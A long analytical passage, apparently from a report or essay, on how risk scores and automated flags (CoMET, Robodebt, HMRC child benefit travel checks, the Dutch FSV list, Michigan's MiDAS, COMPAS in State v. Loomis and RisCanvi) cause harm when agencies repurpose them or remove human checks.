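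A hospital that noticed the poor calibration might take it for ordinary drift and refit the model on recent patients. The new model would correctly predict 30% survival for fast-growing tumours, and the hospital would go on withholding the treatment. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analyse the general problem in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. They compare it to fitting an influenza risk score after vaccination has made the disease rare. The score would suggest that people no longer need the vaccine. They show that if an agency keeps replacing its score in this way, the predictions can swing between two values or settle at a point where the score predicts the outcomes of its own use. One remedy they suggest is to keep a group of people for whom nobody acts on the score.

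The proofs by van Amsterdam and colleagues assume a single yes-or-no feature (such as fast or slow growth), an old policy that treated either everyone or no one, and an unchanged mix of patients. Real agencies rarely meet these conditions, so a rise in AUC is not in itself evidence of harm. But in the researchers' simulations, harmful models with a stable or rising AUC appeared even without extreme treatment effects. The cancer centre's reasoning is also plausible, because doctors already use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients with small cell lung cancer who have a poor outlook.

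### A hospital alarm used for other decisions

Such effects are harder to track when staff find new uses for a score themselves. *Beyond prediction*, by Keim-Malpass, Moorman and colleagues, reports how this happened with CoMET, a monitoring system at the University of Virginia's hospital. Every 15 minutes, CoMET uses heart and breathing signals, laboratory results and other records to estimate how far a patient's risk of sudden deterioration has risen. Its developers trained it on events such as sepsis, bleeding and emergency intubation, and meant it as an early warning. Clinicians in intensive care and on ordinary wards also began using it to judge whether a treatment was working, whether a patient was ready to go home, and how to divide nurses among patients. The paper calls these uses "off-target", by analogy with prescribing a drug for a condition in which nobody has formally studied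 it.

In one case, the score of a 44-year-old transplant patient with an infection rose sharply. His doctors tested the bacteria, found them resistant to his antibiotic and changed the drug, and the score then fell. This seems a sensible use and is close to the original one, because the rising score prompted a laboratory test and the doctors changed the treatment on the basis of the result.

The case for using the score in discharge decisions is weaker. After a heart procedure went wrong, a 73-year-old man had a score of nearly six times the normal risk. Doctors diagnosed and treated pneumonia, his score fell below two, and he went home two days later. He had also improved clinically, so his recovery doesn't show what the score added. His low score estimated his risk while he was monitored and on antibiotics in the hospital, but the discharge decision depended on his risk at home. The same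 difference between risk with and without hospital care made the pneumonia model dangerous for people with asthma.

Keim-Malpass and colleagues present the new uses as a strength, and they are right that nobody can train a separate model for every question a nurse might have. But their evidence consists of two patients who did well and a description of a ward display. They did not measure whether the new uses helped or harmed patients. Two of the five authors work for the company behind the system. The paper calls for hospitals to collect long-term data on how staff use such scores and what happens to patients.

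### Should agencies rely on prediction at all?

Barabas and colleagues argue that the debate about criminal-justice scores has focused too much on accuracy and bias and too little on what the scores are for. A score that treats risk as a fixed trait can give a court a reason not to release someone, but it gives little idea of what would make that person less likely to reoffend. Barabas and colleagues see even pretrial release, which many researchers treat as a pure forecasting task, as a choice among interventions, including jail, whose effects need studying.

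Barabas and colleagues would use machine learning to suggest possible causes of crime and then test ways of addressing them, ideally in randomised experiments. This would supply the evidence that a risk score lacks, but it would be slow. They cite a survey in which only 16% of evaluations of criminal-justice interventions in the United States were randomised, and they acknowledge ethical objections to experimenting on people in custody. Courts will have to decide thousands of cases before the results arrive. Sharma and Wilder had difficulty predicting who benefits, which suggests that experiments will often show whether an action works on average without showing for whom.

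Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that predict a person's future with machine learning and base decisions about that person on the prediction. They found 47 such systems in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight in detail, including COMPAS and the Allegheny tool. Their first objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. They also object that the recorded outcome is often a poor stand-in for the real goal, that training data rarely match the setting where the system is used, and that people's lives are hard to predict. Their remaining objections are that errors affect some groups more than others, that people can't properly contest the decisions, and that some will change their behaviour to get a better score. They found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight cases, and conclude that such systems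 should be considered illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise.

Putting the burden of proof on the agency seems right for a repurposed score, since the agency knows what it has changed and the person flagged usually doesn't. But the definition excludes cases such as HMRC's travel flags and Robodebt, because neither used machine learning or predicted a future event. Wang and colleagues also chose their eight cases for their consequences, and flaws in each of them don't show that the older methods were better. They recognise that human judgement is inconsistent and biased, and that agencies rarely test whether bureaucratic rules achieve their aims.

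The best-known defence of relying on prediction comes from Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who wrote in 2015 about "prediction policy problems". One of their examples is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one has no effect on whether it rains, and everyone knows what an umbrella does, so the decision requires only a good forecast. They argue that many policy decisions are like this. Their main example is hip and knee replacement, which they say does little for a patient who is likely to die soon, because recovery takes so long. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real problem in which an agency could identify the best intervention without studying causes.

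A prediction can sometimes settle a decision, so that reply is too strong if it means otherwise. Among 1,000 people with a 2% risk if left alone, no action can prevent more than 20 bad outcomes. If the action would do more harm than preventing all 20 would do good, the agency can reject it without knowing how well it works. Van Geloven and colleagues make the same point about medicine, that a patient whose risk is low without treatment may not need it, however effective it is. The estimate must be of the risk without treatment, and the pneumonia model's estimate was not. When this condition is met, a prediction can more easily justify leaving people alone than acting on them.

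The critics' argument is weaker for pretrial detention. Detention prevents nearly all missed court dates, so ranking defendants by their risk of missing one also ranks them by how many absences detention would prevent. The umbrella comparison therefore holds, but only for this outcome. A score for missed hearings doesn't predict the damage that jail does to the defendant or any later crime that detention makes more likely.

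Prediction alone is enough when the action doesn't change the predicted outcome or changes it in a known way, and when the action's other benefits and harms are known and vary little from person to person. Checking a benefit file comes close to meeting these conditions, because opening the file doesn't affect whether the claim is wrong, and finding an error of a given size is worth about the same to the agency whoever made it. Stopping a payment is much further from meeting them, because the harm varies widely between families and a score for incorrect claims doesn't predict that harm.

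## Benefit fraud flags that lost their human check

From 2004, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the wages that benefit recipients declared with those their employers reported to the tax office. If the two differed by enough, an official might investigate. From 2015, under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, the same kind of mismatch led to a debt unless the recipient could explain it.

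### From a file review to a debt

Richard Glenn, then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, described the old process in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017). The matching produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year. The department ranked them by risk and investigated about 20,000, because it could not afford to investigate the rest. A compliance officer asked the recipient for payslips and, if these didn't settle the matter, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. The officer could estimate someone's income from an annual total only after trying "every possible means" of finding the real figures. Officers also cleared up clerical mismatches, such as a job the recipient had declared as "Maccas" and the tax office had recorded as McDonald's.

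The new process began in July 2015, when staff applied it by hand to the 100,000 next-riskiest discrepancies. An online system followed in July 2016 with about 1,000 cases, and the full rollout started that September. The department planned 783,000 interventions for 2016–17, about 39 times the old annual number. Limited staff time had in effect set a threshold that kept the department from pursuing its weaker flags, and automation removed that limit.

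A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the Commission's overview. By late 2016, the department was sending 20,000 notices a week, the same number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year. The Commission pointed out that a discrepancy did not necessarily mean an overpayment, and that the files already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the money.

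The online system also shifted the burden of proof to recipients. The department stopped asking employers for payroll records and gave recipients 21 days to explain the difference online. Some of the wages dated back to 2010–11, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. The department left the compliance team's phone number off its letters to push people online. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of recipients made contact after getting a letter, so the department had reason to expect that most people would not reply.

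The department no longer required an officer to investigate a mismatch before it became a debt. It also acted on much weaker flags and treated a missing reply as grounds to charge someone. The tax data and matching rules stayed the same, and officers had already been able to raise debts and add a 10% penalty.

### How averaging produced false debts

Australian law bases a recipient's benefit on what the person earned each fortnight. The tax office's figure was a total for a whole period of employment, and employers often gave that period as the full financial year. When a recipient didn't reply, or accounted for only some of the wages, the system spread the unexplained amount evenly over the fortnights in the period.

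A simplified example shows how this can create a debt that the person doesn't owe. Suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and the department deducts 50 cents for every dollar of wages above A$100. Someone earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing, then loses the job and claims the full benefit for the other half.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
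|---|---|---|
| Actual wages | A$1,500 | A$0 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$500 |
| Averaged wages | A$750 | A$750 |
| Benefit due on averaged wages | no claim | A$175 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$325 |

The system would calculate an overpayment of 13 × A$325 = A$4,225, and the 10% penalty would bring the debt to A$4,647.50, even though the person owes nothing.

Averaging can also err in the recipient's favour. Under the same rules, someone on the benefit all year who earned nothing one fortnight and A$200 the next should lose A$50 of benefit in the second fortnight. Averaging the wages to A$100 a fortnight would miss this reduction. Glenn asked the department how many debts were likely to be too high and how many too low, and it replied that it had done no modelling.

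People who did reply could still end up with an averaged debt. The letter asked them to "confirm" their income, and the system showed them an annual total. One man, whom Glenn calls Mr S, had worked irregular shifts as a security guard and said he had claimed benefit only when he had no work. He accepted the total because it was correct, and the system averaged it and calculated a debt of A$3,777.43. After he asked for a reassessment and gave more detail, the debt fell to zero. According to department figures cited by the Royal Commission, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging by 27 January 2017, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

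### Why the Ombudsman's comparison missed the problem

Glenn concluded in April 2017 that the data matching was "unchanged". He also found that about 20% of the people contacted turned out to owe nothing, which was normal, since the figure had been between 17% and 26% in 2007–2010. He said critics were wrong to call this an error rate, because he thought it was reasonable for a department to ask people about discrepancies and find that some had a good explanation.

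That would be a fair defence of a letter asking a question, but the 20% counted only people whose explanation the department had accepted. Officers had normally checked the other 80% against payslips or payroll records under the old process, whereas under the new one that group included people who had never replied. Suppose 40 of every 100 people flagged owe nothing, but only 20 of them respond with the right evidence. The system would give the other 20 an averaged debt and count them as correct flags, so the no-debt rate would still be 20% even though half of the false positives were missing from it.

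The rate also did not measure whether the debts were the right size. Six of the people who complained to the Ombudsman had their debts reassessed.

| Complainant | First debt | After reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Ms H | A$5,874.53 | A$0 |
| Ms C | A$4,386.09 | A$507.55 |
| Mr S | A$3,777.43 | A$0 |
| Ms G | A$2,914.20 | A$610.07 |
| Ms D | A$2,203.24 | A$332.21 |
| Ms B | A$1,441.64 | A$267.51 |

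Four of the six still owed something, so a no-debt rate would count them as correctly flagged, even though the department had first charged them roughly five to nine times what they owed. Six cases are too few to estimate the overall error, and people who complain are not a representative sample. The department could have estimated the error by recalculating a random sample of debts from real payslips. Glenn suggested that it test a sizeable sample, but he gave his verdict on accuracy without waiting for the results.

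The share of people who owed nothing stayed at 20%, which should also have been surprising. Officers had investigated the 20,000 riskiest discrepancies, while the online system worked through the rest, so equally careful checks would probably have found a higher share who owed nothing. Glenn accepts in a footnote that the full rollout may have included more discrepancies that were not debts, but does not apply this to the 20%. The older figures also came from a separate matching programme, run under a different law.

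The department's 2015 pilot had a similar weakness. About 70% of its cases ended in a debt, with an average of A$2,546, which made the flags look productive. But the pilot generally calculated those debts by spreading the tax office's figures evenly, so the 70% rate could not be used to check whether averaging gave the right answer.

Glenn recognized much of the unfairness. He thought it unreasonable to expect people to find evidence from several years earlier, especially when they couldn't make an employer provide it, and he asked the department to reconsider who should bear the risk of incomplete information. But he also said the debts were accurate given the information the department had at the time, when it had less information because it had stopped collecting it.

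### What the inquiries found

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed. The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". AIhub's *the flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people during the online phase.

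Averaging would have been illegal even if it had been right for nine people in ten, because the law required the department to use actual fortnightly income.

The scheme ran until late 2019, when the Solicitor-General advised the government that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. In 2020, the government settled a class action for A$1.2 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. Evidence from the Royal Commission later led to a second settlement. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), a judge approved that settlement in June 2026, giving about 125,000 people a total of A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. The total cost to the government has passed A$2.4 billion.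 In 2015, the whole package of welfare measures was forecast to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

The harm was not only financial. Some recipients went without food, and some died by suicide. Ms C, one of the people in the table, wrote to the Minister for Social Services that she had lost her job because of the stress of dealing with her debt, which was set at more than eight times what she owed.

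The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. The latter's report, *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026), found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. The report found that the other four, including the former minister and later prime minister Scott Morrison, had not acted corruptly. The anti-corruption commission did not refer anyone to prosecutors because it did not have enough admissible evidence for a criminal case.

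The finding about Wilson helps explain why the Ombudsman's investigation did not stop the scheme. When Glenn's office asked about the 2014 legal warning, Wilson's department replied that the process had since changed to address the lawyers' concerns. The Royal Commission said this was untrue. But the weakness in the 20% comparison was visible in Glenn's own report, and it could go unnoticed without anyone lying to him. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that agencies should publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them.

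### Child benefit: people still made the decisions

In Britain's child benefit case, HMRC told the National Audit Office that its staff made every decision to suspend payments. But staff could catch a wrong flag only by checking evidence that might contradict it, and HMRC had removed the main evidence of that kind.

In the 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants and got back 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Officials removed 79 for simple reasons, such as the claimant having died. The payroll check for signs of a UK job then removed another 527, or 12% of the original matches. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 and suspended their payments at once. It judged 61% of these claimants ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other child benefit enquiries.

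The 61% figure described flags that had already passed the payroll check. HMRC took it as support for suspending payments before hearing from the claimant. When the first rollout began in August 2025, HMRC kept the immediate suspensions but dropped the payroll check that had helped to justify them.

HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff from its tax credits work, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. The check meant telling a real UK job from, say, a pension payment or an overseas employer, which takes some judgement, and HMRC thought it too complicated for beginners. So at a workshop in May 2025 it was moved to the end of the enquiry, after the suspension. Nobody carried out a formal risk assessment, and HMRC did not tell the government's data-sharing board, whose remit did not cover how departments handled individual cases.

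HMRC did not plan the switch from a 12-month to a five-year look-back, and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. The National Audit Office uses figures from April 2026 to compare the outcomes of the two stages.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by a payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
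| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The pilot percentages are lower than the 61% above because they include people whom the payroll check cleared before any enquiry. Including them makes the two columns easier to compare, but it hides a difference in how claimants were treated. People cleared by the payroll check never lost a payment in the pilot, whereas in the rollout HMRC stopped their payments before clearing them. In the pilot, HMRC stopped payments to 1,411 claimants whom it later found eligible, or 39% of everyone suspended. In the rollout, this rose to 14,156 claimants whom it later found eligible or cleared, or 59%.

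Dropping the check explains part of the harm. If HMRC had run its later check before suspending anyone, it would have stopped 18,467 payments instead of 23,794, and 49% of those claimants would have been ineligible instead of 38%. On these figures, the missing check accounts for a little under half of the drop from the pilot's 61% to 38%. It cannot explain the fall from 54% to 38%, since both of those figures include the cases that a payroll check cleared, whenever it took place.

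HMRC attributes the lower rate to how it corrected the problem. From late October, it let claimants confirm their eligibility by phone, without sending documents, and it used a simplified payroll check that was more likely to favour the claimant. The National Audit Office agrees that the phone calls probably made it easier to pass. If this is the whole explanation, the flags were as accurate as in the pilot, and HMRC let some ineligible people keep their benefit.

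That may not be the whole explanation. A long absence four years ago is weaker evidence that someone lives abroad now than one that ended last month, and the longer look-back also made HMRC more likely to question claims for children born after the absence. The pilot's rate may also have been too high, because HMRC ended the payments of people who did not reply, so its count of ineligible claimants probably included some eligible people who failed to send the evidence. As with Robodebt, the flag's measured accuracy depended partly on how hard it was to prove the flag wrong. The figures don't show how much each effect contributed.

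Many of the wrong flags came from known gaps in the travel data. Airlines record who intends to fly, so a claimant who cancelled a trip at the last minute could appear to have left. The data covered only flights, so people who flew out could appear never to have returned if they came home by ferry or, in Northern Ireland, through Dublin and over the land border. About 800 Northern Ireland residents were among those suspended. A payroll check would not have helped everyone, because self-employed people and parents without jobs don't appear in the payroll system.

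Mistakes were also harder to correct than in the pilot. People whose records showed travel to most European countries got a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, which HMRC had not tested, while those whose records showed travel elsewhere got a six-page one. HMRC had predicted that eligible claimants would face only a small administrative burden.

HMRC reacted much faster than the Australian government had. It stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October, apologised, and used the simplified payroll check to restore 5,327 payments by the middle of November. By the end of December, it had finished 93% of the enquiries into claimants it found eligible. It could not say how long, on average, people had gone without money.

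HMRC began the second rollout in March 2026 and restored the payroll check at the start of the process. It added ferry and Channel Tunnel records, excluded people travelling from Northern Ireland to Ireland, and screened out cases in which the child had not yet been born at the time of the absence. It cut the documents required from four to two and at first opened only 50 new cases a week, with a separate team checking every one. It also stopped suspending payments at the start of an enquiry. Claimants now have at least a month to reply before any suspension, so HMRC expects to suspend payments only for those who do not respond.

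Restoring the payroll check would have brought back the conditions of the pilot, in which about four in ten suspended claimants were eligible. Waiting a month before suspending payments goes further, because everyone who answers receives a letter instead of losing a payment. HMRC could have tested this milder version in the pilot but did not, so the pilot provided no evidence that an immediate suspension worked better than a letter.

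HMRC has a reasonable case for using the data. The first rollout found 9,010 ineligible claims, and HMRC estimates gross savings of £60 million from it. The National Audit Office thinks HMRC should not give up on such methods. But the government expanded the scheme because of an estimated return of £14 for every £1 spent, which included only the fraud and error prevented and what HMRC spent to prevent it. The estimate left out the effect on a family of a month without child benefit. HMRC also points to its low compensation bill, which was £3,200 for 51 people by April 2026. But HMRC offered compensation only to claimants who could show financial loss or distress, so the bill is a poor measure of the harm the suspensions did.

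HMRC kept the 12-week rule and the immediate suspension between the pilot and the first rollout. It changed the check, the staff and some of the letters, and did not notice that the period covered by the matching had also changed.

### A Dutch fraud list used to refuse payment plans

Australia and Britain kept using the flag within the same programme, while Dutch officials also used fraud suspicions to make decisions about people's debts. From 2013 until early 2020, the Dutch tax office used a database of possible fraud cases called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV, or fraud signalling facility), which held entries on more than 270,000 people. An entry recorded a suspicion or a lead for an inspector to follow up, not proof of fraud.

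The Dutch Data Protection Authority, the country's privacy regulator, investigated the tax office's fraud list and fined the office €3.7 million in 2022. It found that people on the list could be refused debt relief or a plan to pay their tax debt in instalments. An inspector can use a weak lead as a reason to open a file, and reading the file may show that the suspicion is wrong. An official deciding on a payment plan has to judge whether the person can pay and on what terms. If that official treats the entry as proof of bad faith, the person may be refused a plan because of a suspicion nobody has tested.

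The regulator also found that the tax office had no legal basis for the list, kept entries for too long, and held information that was wrong or out of date. The tax office had not specified in advance what the list was for, so it was hard to object that refusing a payment plan fell outside its purpose. Unlike a tested score, the list had no measured accuracy, so later users had no validation to misread. An entry passed unchanged from one kind of decision to another, where a different decision-maker used it for a different action, often without the investigation that should have come in between.

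The list overlapped with a larger scandal over childcare benefit. The tax office's benefits branch used a risk model to choose applications for officials to check. For years, the branch demanded back a whole year's benefit over small mistakes, such as a missing signature or an unpaid share of the childcare fees. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and officials had wrongly treated many of them as fraudsters. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The privacy regulator found that the branch had unlawfully used applicants' nationality, including in its risk model.

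The childcare case is a less clear example of repurposing. The model selected applications for manual checks throughout, and much of the harm came from a recovery rule that was just as severe for parents whom officials had selected in other ways. The case does show that a human check can do little to catch a model's errors. Amnesty International found that the officials who reviewed high-risk applications were not told why the model had selected each one. They could check the parent's paperwork for mistakes, but they could not tell whether the model had made one.

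### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Robodebt charged people a penalty on top of debts they might not owe. Michigan's unemployment agency went further and used an automated system to accuse people of fraud. It introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to replace an older computer system. MiDAS compared what people said in their unemployment benefit claims with what employers reported. It could also spread someone's earnings evenly over a calendar quarter, so a person who worked for the first few weeks and then lost the job seemed to have been working while claiming.

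When the records disagreed, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire that included a question about whether they had intentionally given false information. It often went to an online account the person had stopped using after finding work. If the person didn't answer within about ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud without any staff member reviewing the case. The state then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest, and could take it from wages and tax refunds.

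Fraud requires intent, which even a large mismatch between two records can't show. An examiner could have phoned the claimant or the employer and found a wrong date or an honest misunderstanding.

The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in 2015 and later reviewed its past cases.

| Fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Number reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the system alone | 40,195 | 85% |
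| Made with some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier review of the first 22,427 automatic findings had put the error rate at 93%. These are unusually direct measurements of false positives because the agency rechecked the cases whether or not people had complained. In Robodebt, by contrast, a false debt that nobody challenged could still be counted as correct.

Michigan's MiDAS was a new system, not simply an old score with a harsher penalty attached. Its flags still relied on mismatches between claims and employers' reports, as they had when staff decided such cases. But the state changed what it was willing to conclude from a mismatch and removed the person who might have found another explanation.

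The difference between 85% and 44% suggests that staff caught some of the errors, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Even with staff involved, more than four in ten findings were wrong. The agency had put people back into some of the decisions without making sure they had the time, evidence or instructions to disagree with the system.

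## Recidivism and policing scores moved from treatment and prevention to punishment

Wrong flags are harder to catch in criminal justice than in benefits. A benefit claimant wrongly accused of fraud can sometimes produce a payslip, but someone wrongly marked as likely to reoffend has no similar evidence, because the score is about a crime that hasn't happened. If a court locks that person up, nobody will find out what they would have done if free.

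### COMPAS and the presentence report

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) uses a person's criminal file and an interview. Its report rates three risks from one to ten: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general, and violent reoffending. A separate section lists needs, such as housing, work and treatment for addiction. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes COMPAS as a tool that Northpointe designed to help corrections departments place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment.

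David Thompson, a psychologist who testified in that case, explained that departments used it to sort people into risk categories for estimating budgets, then used the needs part to send individuals to suitable programmes. Errors about individuals matter less in budgeting, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out across thousands of people. In sentencing, an underestimate for one defendant doesn't make up for an overestimate for another.

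Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012. The department's staff also write presentence reports, which give judges background on offenders, and they attached COMPAS results to many of these reports. Nobody rebuilt the model for judges, and the state had not yet finished testing it on Wisconsin offenders.

The department recommended using the scores to choose whom to target with interventions and which risk factors to address during supervision, but warned against using them to decide how harsh a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, by Loomis's lawyer (Rosenberg, 2015), reproduces the page containing this warning.

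### What the court decided in *State v. Loomis*

In 2013, prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The prosecutor told the judge that the ratings should help determine the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and the risk tools, which suggested he was at "extremely high risk to re-offend". Loomis received six years in prison and five years of supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half years.

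Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. Thompson testified for him, and the state called no expert in reply. Thompson said that courts should not use COMPAS to decide whether to imprison people, because it was not designed for that. A judge who did so, he said, ran a "tremendous risk" of overestimating how dangerous a defendant was. The judge did not know how COMPAS weighed a defendant's history, or even whether it compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Thompson also pointed out that even if 95% of defendants who go to trial are convicted, a court can't convict the next one without a trial.

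The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the scores.

| A judge may use a COMPAS risk score to help | A judge may not use it |
|---|---|
| divert low-risk offenders from prison | to determine whether someone goes to prison |
| assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community | to determine how severe the sentence is |
| set the conditions of probation and supervision | as the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community |

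The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. In addition, every presentence report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and carry five warnings:

- The company keeps its method secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.
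- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, has not been validated for Wisconsin, and needs constant monitoring.
- It was developed for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court's last warning concerns repurposing. A sentence can aim at deterrence, rehabilitation, punishment for its own sake, and keeping a dangerous person away from others. A reoffending score doesn't address all of these aims, so the court called it a "poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence.

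The sentence stood because the trial judge later said that COMPAS had only supported conclusions drawn from the other evidence, and that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without it. The justices accepted this and found that the judge had given the score little or no weight. They also noted that the judge had seen the department's warning, and that Loomis's lawyer had conceded that Loomis would not have challenged the sentence if it had not mentioned COMPAS.

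### Can "one factor among many" be enforced?

The uses in the table's two columns overlap. If a judge decides that someone can't be supervised safely in the community, the usual alternative is prison, so a score that informs the decision about supervision also informs the decision to imprison. Similarly, if low scores divert some defendants from prison, others go there partly because their scores were not low. In practice, the only remaining limit on using a score to imprison someone is that it must not be the deciding factor.

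Read strictly, that rule means the score must never change the outcome. But a choice between prison and probation has only two outcomes, so a score that never tips a close case has no effect, and there would be no reason to show it to the judge. Read loosely, the rule only requires the judge to give other reasons that would be enough to support the sentence. An appeals court can check this, but the test is easy to pass, since the seriousness of the crime and a long record would justify prison for many defendants who might have received probation if the judge had not seen the score.

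Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the limit in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. But an appeals court can't tell whether a judge considered the score or relied on it. It has the transcript and the judge's later account, and a judge defending a sentence has a reason to say that the score made no difference. The judge may also sincerely believe this and be wrong.

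ProPublica's 2016 investigation *Machine Bias* described another Wisconsin case, in which Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail, but after seeing Zilly's COMPAS scores, the judge rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. At a later hearing, the judge said the sentence would probably have been eighteen months without COMPAS, and reduced it to that. The score's effect on the sentence came to light because the judge acknowledged it.

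Tim Brennan, who created COMPAS, testified for Zilly at that hearing. Brennan said he had not designed the software for sentencing and had at first wanted to keep it out of the courts. He had gradually softened because courts make so many important decisions, but he did not like the idea of a decision based on COMPAS alone, a position close to the rule in *Loomis*. According to Thompson, the training manuals said that COMPAS should not be used in sentencing at all. ProPublica reported after the *Loomis* ruling that makers of many similar tools also say their tools were not intended for sentencing.

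Northpointe asked to file a brief in *Loomis* on the history and accuracy of COMPAS, but the court refused. Justice Shirley Abrahamson called this a mistake. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers, and she wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get". She would have required judges to explain on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to each case.

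The written warnings may not help much either. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *State v. Loomis*, argues that they call for scepticism without specifying how much judges should discount a score. For instance, the warning about minority offenders refers only to "questions". It omits ProPublica's finding from Broward County, Florida, that black defendants who did not reoffend were wrongly labelled high risk about twice as often as white ones, and Northpointe's reasons for disputing that analysis. The comment also cites research on anchoring, people's tendency to keep their judgements close to a number they have seen, even when the evidence behind it is weak. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, told ProPublica that a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely, all else being equal, whatever instructions judges receive.

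The limit would be easier to enforce if it controlled what judges see. A department could leave the risk bars out of the presentence report and send them to the probation officer after sentencing, while still giving the judge the needs assessment, which Loomis did not challenge. Judges would then also lose the score when deciding whether to divert people from prison, where the court thought it useful. The court's warnings are a weak form of purpose-binding because they state the score's purpose but rely on the judge to comply.

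### RisCanvi: a prison score quoted against release

Catalan prisons introduced the risk assessment tool RisCanvi in 2009. According to the Eticas Foundation, its ultimate aim, as stated in public documents, was to improve the treatment of inmates. RisCanvi combines 20 fixed facts about a prisoner, such as age at first offence, with 23 that can change, such as education, and sorts people into low, medium and high risk. Its model counts reoffending only when a person enters prison to serve a new sentence within five years of release, which is a stricter measure than that of COMPAS, which counts a new arrest.

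The evidence that prosecutors quoted the tool's original scores after staff had lowered them comes from a 2026 newspaper article by Jiménez Arandia in *Público*. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* cites the article and calls this use "out-of-scope". It also cites research finding that recidivism assessments are most accurate when trained professionals follow a structured method and can overrule the model.

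Boards of staff in Catalan prisons decide on temporary leave and propose whether a prisoner should move to a stricter or more open regime. *Las Juntas de Tratamiento en prisión* (Pedrosa, 2025) reports an average of 872 such decisions a week in 2023. The law requires the boards to judge vague matters, such as whether a prisoner has an "anomalous" personality, and some judges and prosecutors demand criteria that are not in the law. The lack of time and clear standards helps explain why a "high risk" score, which is easy to cite and hard to rebut, is useful in an argument.

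Prosecutors may have opposed these releases anyway. El Món's *Aquests són els motius del bloqueig sistemàtic de la fiscalia* (2026) reports on a study by the criminologist Albert González-Jiménez, who found that prosecutors take a defensive approach and obstruct the release of people they consider dangerous. If so, the score may have given them another argument for a position they already held. Nobody has shown how many prisoners stayed in prison longer because of a quoted score.

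The June 2026 paper shows that the score is weak evidence. Ashwin Singh and Carlos Castillo worked with Catalan justice department researchers to write an algorithm that applies the legal rules to determine who has reoffended. They ran it on about 17,500 releases between 2010 and 2019, a dataset 17 times larger than the one behind the current model. They then tested the model on 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% returned to prison within five years.

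The current model made correct predictions for 71.5% of the prisoners, compared with 71% if it had predicted that nobody would return. The current model missed 84% of those who returned and wrongly flagged 5% of those who did not. The paper also develops new models and proposes giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of them produces. The approximate numbers of people below follow from the error rates the paper reports.

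| 1,881 people released in 2019 | Current model | Proposed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as likely to return | 155 | 745 |
| Flagged and returned | 85 | 375 |
| Flagged and did not return | 70 | 370 |
| Returned but not flagged | 460 | 170 |
| Positive predictive value | 55% | 50% |

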